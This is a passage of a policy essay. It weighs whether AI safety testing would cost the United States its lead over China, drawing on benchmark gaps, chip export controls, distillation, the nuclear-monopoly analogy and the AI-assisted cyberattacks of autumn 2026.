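American drug regulation shows that money and deadlines can reduce a backlog. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. Abiri notes that the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. He infers that good procedures can make development faster, but his figures compare a well-funded regulator with a poorly funded one, not with the absence of regulation. They also exclude the years of clinical trials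 before a review begins. A legislature that requires AI testing should therefore also pay for enough testers.

Abiri's other evidence that rules speed up an industry is mixed. British financial start-ups that joined a regulator's "sandbox", a scheme for trying out products under supervision, raised about 15 percent more money. This is fair evidence that investors like a regulator's attention, though the regulator chose which companies could join. He also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth, but it covered digital assets such as cryptocurrency, not AI.

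### Chips and electricity

So far, safety rules may not be among the most important things slowing AI industries. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China. In the United States, electricity is a more pressing limit. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that power plants completed in 2023 had typically taken almost five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating. Developers can avoid some of that wait by building generators beside their data centers, so the wait doesn't translate directly into months of lost AI progress.

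Regulation also causes some of the delay in building power plants, through permits and grid procedures. A government that wants its AI companies to move faster could shorten those procedures, or admit more foreign engineers, as Bradford recommends for Europe. Either change might save more time than a month of safety testing takes, without leaving a dangerous model untested.

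## Whether a lead lasts and makes the leader safer

A month of safety testing matters much more to a country that is two months ahead than to one that is two years ahead. In June 2026 Sacks, who had by then left the White House, estimated that the US led China by six to nine months. He warned that it could lose that lead through overregulation, according to Moriarty's *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). Several measurements support his estimate, but others suggest a much smaller or much larger gap.

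### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of what models can do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing center, made a separate estimate in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could carry out cyberattacks, and Shen (2026) reported the scores in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Caixin Global (2026) summarized Stanford University's 2026 AI Index.

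| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Caixin Global, on Stanford's index | Best American and Chinese models, early 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models from any country since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
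| Shen, on the cyberattack tests | Kimi K3 and top American models, July 2026 | 32.2 percent against an average of 76.2 |

The best open models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, so the fourth row is also a rough guide to China's position. The American lead in 2026 was therefore probably between four and nine months. These tests cover only released models. The leading American companies have stronger ones in-house, so the real gap may be larger, unless Chinese companies are holding back just as much.

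Abiri argues that leads in AI do not last. He cites the 2025 edition of Stanford's index, in which the American lead on one ranking fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The lead was 2.7 percent in the next edition, which suggests that the gap then stopped closing.

Percentages like these are a poor measure of ability. People compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, and the ranking converts their choices into ratings like those in chess. If the top model had a rating of 1,500, a gap of 2.7 percent would be about 40 points, and people would prefer its answer about 56 percent of the time. If the organizers added 1,000 points to every rating, the same gap would shrink to 1.6 percent, although no model had changed. Most people also ask fairly easy questions, which two good models answer about equally well.

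Researchers measure a gap in months by finding when the leader first reached the follower's current score. Epoch AI gave DeepSeek's V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, about the same score as a Google model from the end of March, so V3.2 was about eight months behind.

A short lag can mean a large difference in ability. Open models in 2026 trailed the best models by four months and 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The best models had gained 14 points a year after September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate 8 points would take seven months. The leaders probably improved faster in 2026, so each month of lead represented more progress than before.

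The apparent size of a lead also depends on the test. Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 19 on which K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that some analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". Three days later, British and American government testers published much worse results for K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can build a complete attack from a known software flaw. A government that fears cyberattacks should give more weight to these results than to Moonshot's, because developers choose which benchmarks to publish and can train for familiar ones.

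The largest gap between the United States and China is in computing power. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment estimates that China has about a tenth as much. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, a rival with a tenth as much should be roughly 20 months behind. Chinese models are much less than 20 months behind. American companies use a large part of their chips to serve customers, and Chinese developers are good at doing more with fewer chips and also learn from American work.

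### How rivals catch up

Published research is the easiest way to learn from a competitor. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in September 2024 and kept most of the details secret. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its own, along with a paper explaining the method, which developers everywhere could then use. The essay *America First* notes that American companies have also adopted several techniques that Chinese companies pioneered.

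Open models spread abilities even faster, because the recipient needs no expertise in training a model. Anyone who downloads one can also remove its safeguards. However, Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China to stop making its most powerful models freely available. That would keep them from some criminals, but also make it harder for outsiders to measure China's progress.

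Chinese companies also train their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) treats this as free riding because American companies pay for the discoveries and their rivals get them cheaply. Sheehan attributes China's reliance on distillation to its shortage of computing power.

Theft could quickly erase a lead. Lohn (2026) told a US government commission on China that Beijing might want to steal models, the algorithms and unwritten know-how for training them, or the chips they run on. A stolen model would be as capable as the original, though the thief would still need chips to run it and know-how to build the next one. Researchers who change employers take some of that know-how with them. In December 2025, the Chinese company Tencent appointed a former OpenAI researcher as its chief AI scientist.

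A government that requires developers to protect their models against spies may lengthen its country's lead and also keep the models from criminals. A rule that made developers publish their training methods would shorten the lead. Sacks warns about overregulation as if all such rules had the same effect on the lead.

### What could preserve a lead

Anthropic's paper on competition with China cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Export controls prevent China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it struggles to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. American companies also have more money. Stanford's index put private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion.

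Chinese companies have partly evaded the controls by smuggling chips and renting American ones in other countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted such rentals and blacklisted seven Southeast Asian companies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that if Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud providers, the American advantage would fall from 7 to 1 in 2027 to 5 to 1 in 2030, or to 3 to 1 if China learns to make many more chips. Under strict controls, the advantage would be 12 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it would rise to 17 to 1 if Chinese chipmaking disappoints, but fall to 5 to 1 if it succeeds.

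A strict policy and a lenient one can therefore end at the same 5 to 1 ratio, depending on what Chinese factories produce. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls would push China to build those factories sooner. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began and still has not caught up. Both could be right, since controls may slow China for several years and also make it more determined to do without American chips.

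AI that speeds up AI research could matter more than any of this. Rhodium Group says the fundamental question is whether fully automated research would give the front-runner a decisive lead or take effect gradually.

Suppose China is seven months behind and automation doubles the speed of American research. If China automates its own research seven months later and gets the same doubling, it is still seven months behind. But the Americans now make as much progress in seven months as they used to make in fourteen, so the difference in ability has doubled. If the speedup also depends on chips, as Anthropic expects, China gets less than a doubling and falls further behind in time as well. Automated research could thus make a lead of the same length much more valuable. Slowing down would also lose the leader more progress, and it would be harder to understand each model before the next one arrived.

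### Would slowing America slow China?

In September 2026 Trump argued that slowing American AI would let China win. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), a news report, describes the opposite argument, that a slowdown in the United States would force Chinese companies to slow down too, because they learn from the best American models. The argument compares the United States to a speedboat and China to a water skier towed behind it.

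How far this is true depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. In a hypothetical example, both countries progress at the same speed and the United States is six months ahead. The United States then halves its speed, so it makes six months' worth of progress each year.

- If China copies nothing, it keeps its old speed and catches up after one year.
- If half of China's progress comes from copying, that half slows along with the American frontier. China makes nine months' worth of progress a year and needs two years to catch up.
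- If all of China's progress comes from copying, it never catches up.

The comparison to a water skier fits only the last case, because a skier has no engine. Chinese companies have skilled researchers and could put more effort into original work if there were less to copy. Even in the middle case, though, a government that wants to slow down would have twice as long to do safety research or negotiate before losing its lead.

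*America First* makes the same argument about distillation and admits that it is speculation. The essay calls for measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from publicly available American models. It also points out that foreign companies can only distill models they can use. A rule that delayed public release but let research continue inside the company might slow China without slowing the United States. But such a rule, like a test required only before release, would do nothing about accidents inside the company.

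If Sheehan is right that China distills American models because it lacks chips, selling it more chips would make it less dependent on those models, and an American slowdown would then hold it back less. This helps explain why Amodei wants both pacing and strict export controls.

### Whether China is in the same race

Lohn told the commission that China appears to be competing in a different race from American companies. He said those companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) whatever it costs, hoping for systems that can replace much of the workforce and improve themselves. Beijing has put more emphasis on using AI throughout the economy and government, through a program called AI+.

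Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. He worried that American talk of such a race could start one. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, also question how real the race is, and compare the alarm over DeepSeek with the alarm over Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that convinced many Americans in 1957 that their country was falling behind. Many then came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful of long-range missiles, far fewer than the United States.

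Beijing's policy on chips supports the doubters. According to Rhodium Group, the government is trying to do without American chips so that its own industry will grow. A government that expected AGI to decide everything within two years would more likely buy every chip it could get. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi also called for strong regulation and oversight of AI. Chinese academics make a similar case in Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), where Xin Qiang of Fudan University complains that containing China has distracted Washington from safety. The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, so it is better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to believe than of what Beijing plans.

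But several Chinese companies are clearly trying to match the best American models. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. China could become dangerous with AI well short of AGI, and its leaders could still decide to race.

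The doubters therefore have a good answer to the claim that China will certainly sprint for AGI if the United States slows down, but a weaker answer to the claim that Chinese AI is a military threat. A mistaken belief in a race can explain why a government holds back from regulating AI, but it cannot justify holding back once better evidence is available.

### What a lead buys

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the most detailed cases for American primacy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to compress decades of military progress into a few years, so that even a modest lead could be decisive. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with far more advanced weapons defeated Iraq's large army with few losses. He also thought a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because a country only two months ahead could not pause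 to solve a safety problem without risking its lead.

Anthropic gives an example of how the leader can use its time. In April 2026 it gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a comparable open model appears about four months later, as the average for 2026 suggests, those flaws will already be fixed when attackers get it. This benefit of being first depends on holding the model back from the public while defenders work, so a company rushing to sell its model would lose it.

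Even if the United States is well ahead of China, an American company may have American rivals close behind it, so the national lead does not give that company time to slow down. The country can use its lead for safety only if a rule binds every American developer. People who value a lead because it gives time for safety work therefore have a reason to support domestic regulation. The plan to race first and regulate later leaves that time unused.

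In *Against Racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq had none in 1991. Aschenbrenner replies that sufficiently advanced AI could defeat even a nuclear deterrent, for instance by locating submarines. But the more decisive a lead would be, the more reason the rival has to prevent it. A Chinese government that believed AI could defeat its deterrent might attack before it lost the ability to retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider such nuclear instability one of the main dangers of racing, along with the loss of time for safety research. They favor cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, because these could bring most of the benefits at much lower risk.

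The early nuclear age is the closest test of whether a lead lets a country set the terms. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one that spies had helped it build. In 1946 the Americans proposed to put atomic energy under international control and give up their bombs once the system was working. The Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. In 1948 they blockaded West Berlin despite the American monopoly. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up.

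The monopoly may still have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe. But it is evidence against Anthropic's view that talks go best when the United States is far ahead. A country that is behind has reason to fear that an agreement will keep it there. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can work with China on safety without trusting it, sharing the best US models or slowing US development. If so, at least some cooperation does not require a commanding lead.

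### The attacks of autumn 2026

The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 came from people without leading models of their own, whereas the race-first argument locates the danger mainly in a rival with the best model. On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to other companies' models. In Japan the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but nobody has established how many.

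The United States had a large lead in this skill when the attacks began. Two months earlier, its top models had scored more than twice as high as K3 in the British and American tests. The lead did not stop criminals, because a model well behind the frontier can still be good enough to break into a poorly protected company. Some dangerous users also choose the leader's products. In September Anthropic disclosed that people in China, Russia and Iran had used Claude in cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance.

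Race-first advocates could reply that American safety rules would not have bound the Chinese companies behind many open models. They are right, which is a reason to seek common rules on releasing such models. But American law can make American companies check who is buying access and stop illegal resale. The British agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A government can require hospitals, banks and power companies to follow that practice whether its AI industry is eight months ahead or behind.
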